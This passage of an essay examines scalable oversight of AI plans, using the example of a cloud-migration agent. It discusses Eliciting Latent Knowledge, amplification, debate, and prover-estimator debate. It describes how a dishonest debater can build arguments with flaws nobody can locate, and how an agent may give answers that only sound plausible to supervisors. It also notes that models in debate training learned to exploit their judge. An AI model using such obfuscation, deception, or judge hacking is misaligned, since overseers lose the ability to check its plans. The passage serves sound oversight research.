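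The result is also difficult to apply to oversight because a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's strength is well established and its goal is known. But if the infrastructure team learned to choose the same steps as its agent, it could imitate the agent's plan and might still be unable to tell whether the plan was safe.

### When the concepts don't match

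Some ideas may be impossible to teach in the time available. Barnes and Christiano, two alignment researchers, describe this problem in *Debate update*, a 2020 report on experiments. An expert can be justifiably 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. The expert's more sophisticated concepts make the argument shorter, and the expert may trust them because of long experience rather than any simpler argument.

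An AI system could stand in the same relation to all human experts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short for an AI may be too long for the AI to write out in a form that people can judge. For instance, if the length of the version for people grew with the square of the number of steps in the AI's version, an argument of 10,000 steps would become one of 100 million.

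Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made the gap between a model's concepts and human ones central to their report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Suppose the cloud agent predicts the effects of a migration with internal concepts that match nothing in the team's vocabulary. The team asks whether any service will fail. Developers can train the agent to answer such questions by rewarding it when people judge its answer correct. Two quite different habits would earn that reward:

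- The agent translates what it knows into the team's terms and reports it.
- The agent works out what the team would conclude from the evidence the team can see, and says that.

Training can't distinguish honest answers from answers that sound plausible to human supervisors, because the two agree in every case that people can check. They differ when the agent has information about a failure that the team could not detect, which is when the team most needs an honest answer. Barnes and Christiano expect ordinary incentives to favour the plausible answer. A probe trained on human labels has a similar weakness, since it may learn to predict what the labellers would believe.

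The second premise is therefore false where people can test a plan independently, and it can be false where they can learn the idea behind the plan. It is most plausible where they can do neither and have to rely on the system's own account of what its plan will do.

### Splitting a judgement into pieces

Researchers have tried to avoid this dependence by dividing a judgement that is too hard for a person into easier ones. In amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model. For example, the team could divide "Will this migration disturb any service?" into one question per account, let the copies answer and combine the results. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the new model help in the next round, so each generation can take on harder questions.

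Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in the same year. Two models argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The model traces the function step by step and defends the result. The critic objects to a step that relies on a library, and the model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, which doesn't require understanding the rest of the program.

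Debate can isolate a mistake quickly when the critic knows where it is. If an argument has 1,024 steps and each round halves the part in dispute, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could settle very complex questions this way, but their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on this research, hopes that debate will let a person fully understand why an answer is correct, with little deference to the model. In the program example, the judge seems to understand less than that. The judge would know who was right about the library, but would trust the result because the critic had a strong incentive to find a worse mistake and did not find one. Whether that trust is justified depends on how good critics are at finding mistakes.

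### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They chose physics questions that would be hard for the judges, whom they had screened for careful reasoning. They stopped several tricks, such as vague answers and words whose meaning changed during the debate. But they found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

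Such an argument can be built without any knowledge of where its flaw lies. Suppose a debater has to defend F, "the migration will disturb no service", which is false. She picks some claim A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, such as "the payroll program can read from the new storage", and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first statement is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The debater defending F can then defend each statement by the same method, with a new claim that is about equally likely to be true or false. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 statements, of which exactly one is false, and she still doesn't know which.

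Take a round number of 1,000 steps with one flaw. If the team checks 50 steps at random, it finds the flaw with probability

50 / 1,000 = 5 per cent.

For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to check 950. Clean steps also tell the team very little. If it thought at first that the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, then after 50 clean steps the probability of a flaw is still

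0.95 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 49 per cent.

The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false, perhaps because similar migrations have usually broken something, but can say only that each step is probably fine. A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart.

Barnes and Christiano argue that a judge may not be able to recognize a bad argument by how suspicious it looks, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and an expert's suspicion may rest on an intuition that the judge doesn't share. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. Amplification has the corresponding problem if someone divides a question into parts that the model can't answer.

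Random checks work much better on an argument that fails only if it has many flaws. If at least 60 of the 1,000 steps must be wrong for the conclusion to fail, and it does fail, 50 checks would find at least one error more than 95 per cent of the time. The team can use random checks for the claim that a migration will save about a fifth of the bill, because it rests on many separate estimates. They work less well for the claim that the migration will disturb no service, because one wrong step can make it false.

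### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and two of his co-authors had earlier avoided obfuscation by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, but this gives up the main advantage of splitting it. The newer protocol keeps the splitting and no longer requires the critic to name the flaw. One model, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the estimator, gives probabilities:

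1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim in question.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims and declares the estimator's probability too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely different combinations of them are.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains in proportion to the difference if it declared the right direction, and loses if it declared the wrong one.
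5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats.
6. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give the claim itself a probability of zero and each subclaim 0.9. These numbers are consistent, because the estimator expects exactly one of the ten to fail. The prover now has to show that one of them is wrong. If it picks a subclaim and bets that 0.9 is too low, its average gain is

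0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.

The prover does no better by betting that 0.9 is too high. It also gets none of the reward offered at the start for agreeing with the estimator about the original claim. Obfuscation helped the prover in ordinary debate because the critic couldn't find the flaw, but it hurts the prover here because the prover can't find the flaw either.

An honest prover can win reliably only if its argument is stable and breaks down into questions it can answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To remove the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be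 true, ρ is 10, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each can add up to a 10 per cent chance that one of them fails.

This number determines how strong a signal training receives. An honest prover can secure an average reward of at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹,

where d is the number of levels. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, the argument has 1,000 final steps. The guaranteed reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Developers would need roughly 64 debates before they saw a useful signal in the stable case, leaving aside constant factors. They would need about 1,000 if every step had to hold, which is no better than a critic that picks subclaims at random.

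The protocol tends to reject arguments that are not stable enough, even when they are correct. A dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument unstable, so this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. But the claims that operators most want to verify, such as "no service will fail" or "no backup will be lost", often depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

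Several gaps remain between the theorem and a working method. The proof shows that a good estimator exists and doesn't need much more computation than the prover if each claim has few subclaims. But the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof's procedure for constructing the estimator also requires the true answers, so developers couldn't run it and would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good. Finally, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it could still fail for the most important plan.

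In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of the theorem with a new definition of stability, because three of them had found an error in the earlier main result. Experts needed a year to repair this proof about checking long arguments, which is a small example of how hard such arguments can be to check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not test the protocol on any models and leave such experiments for later work. They report that debates between language models, with another model as judge, have shown some positive signs on standard datasets. The title of a July 2026 research update, *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, suggests that models proposed more accurate answers but also learned to exploit the judge. The protocol remains only a promising design for checking plans until someone trains capable models in the prover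 and estimator roles on questions that people find hard.

### Is it enough to know the aim, the limits and where to stop?

The third premise treats evaluating a plan and reading it as the same thing. The infrastructure team needs to know what the agent is trying to do, what it will not do, and when the team can still stop it. The team doesn't need to know why each step works or whether the plan is the best available. Similarly, few airline passengers could explain the descent, but they know where the plane is going and trust the rules that limit the pilot.

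Passengers can do this because other people can judge pilots and planes. If no one can judge a plan, the team has to learn the plan's aim, limits and stopping points from something other than an expert's opinion of it.

The aim matters most, since the forecast about Deep Blue depended on it. Barnes and Christiano suggest that a model that recommends a plan for its expected consequences should also report those consequences to people. For the cloud agent, this would mean reporting that the new arrangement saves a fifth of the bill and leaves one copy of each backup instead of two. The team could reject the plan over the lost backups without understanding how the agent found it. This works only if the report is honest and the consequences fit into human concepts. The concept-mismatch problem therefore remains, but it is smaller because the team needs a translation of only the results.

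Limits are easier to secure because account permissions or a monitor like Soteria's can enforce them even if nobody understands the plan. But tight limits also exclude good plans. In chess, a rule against exchanging a queen for two lesser pieces would have prevented many blunders, but it would also have ruled out AlphaZero's winning idea.

Knowing where to stop a plan takes more understanding than people might expect. Suppose a grandmaster had the authority to take over from AlphaZero and did so just after it gave up its queen. She would have to play on without her strongest piece, in a position whose advantages she might not see. So if the infrastructure team can't follow its agent's plan, it must require in advance that the plan include stopping points where the system works properly, even if this rules out some faster plans.

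The team could also use these stopping points to test a plan that it can't evaluate as a whole. It could let the agent reorganise one account, then watch the services for a month before deciding about the next. People can check each result. This works for harms that appear quickly, but a company that has lost its second set of backups won't notice until the first set fails.

People can know enough about some plans without understanding the details, so the third premise is too strong. It does hold for a plan whose aim the operator has to take on trust and whose worst effects would appear only after the last chance to stop it.
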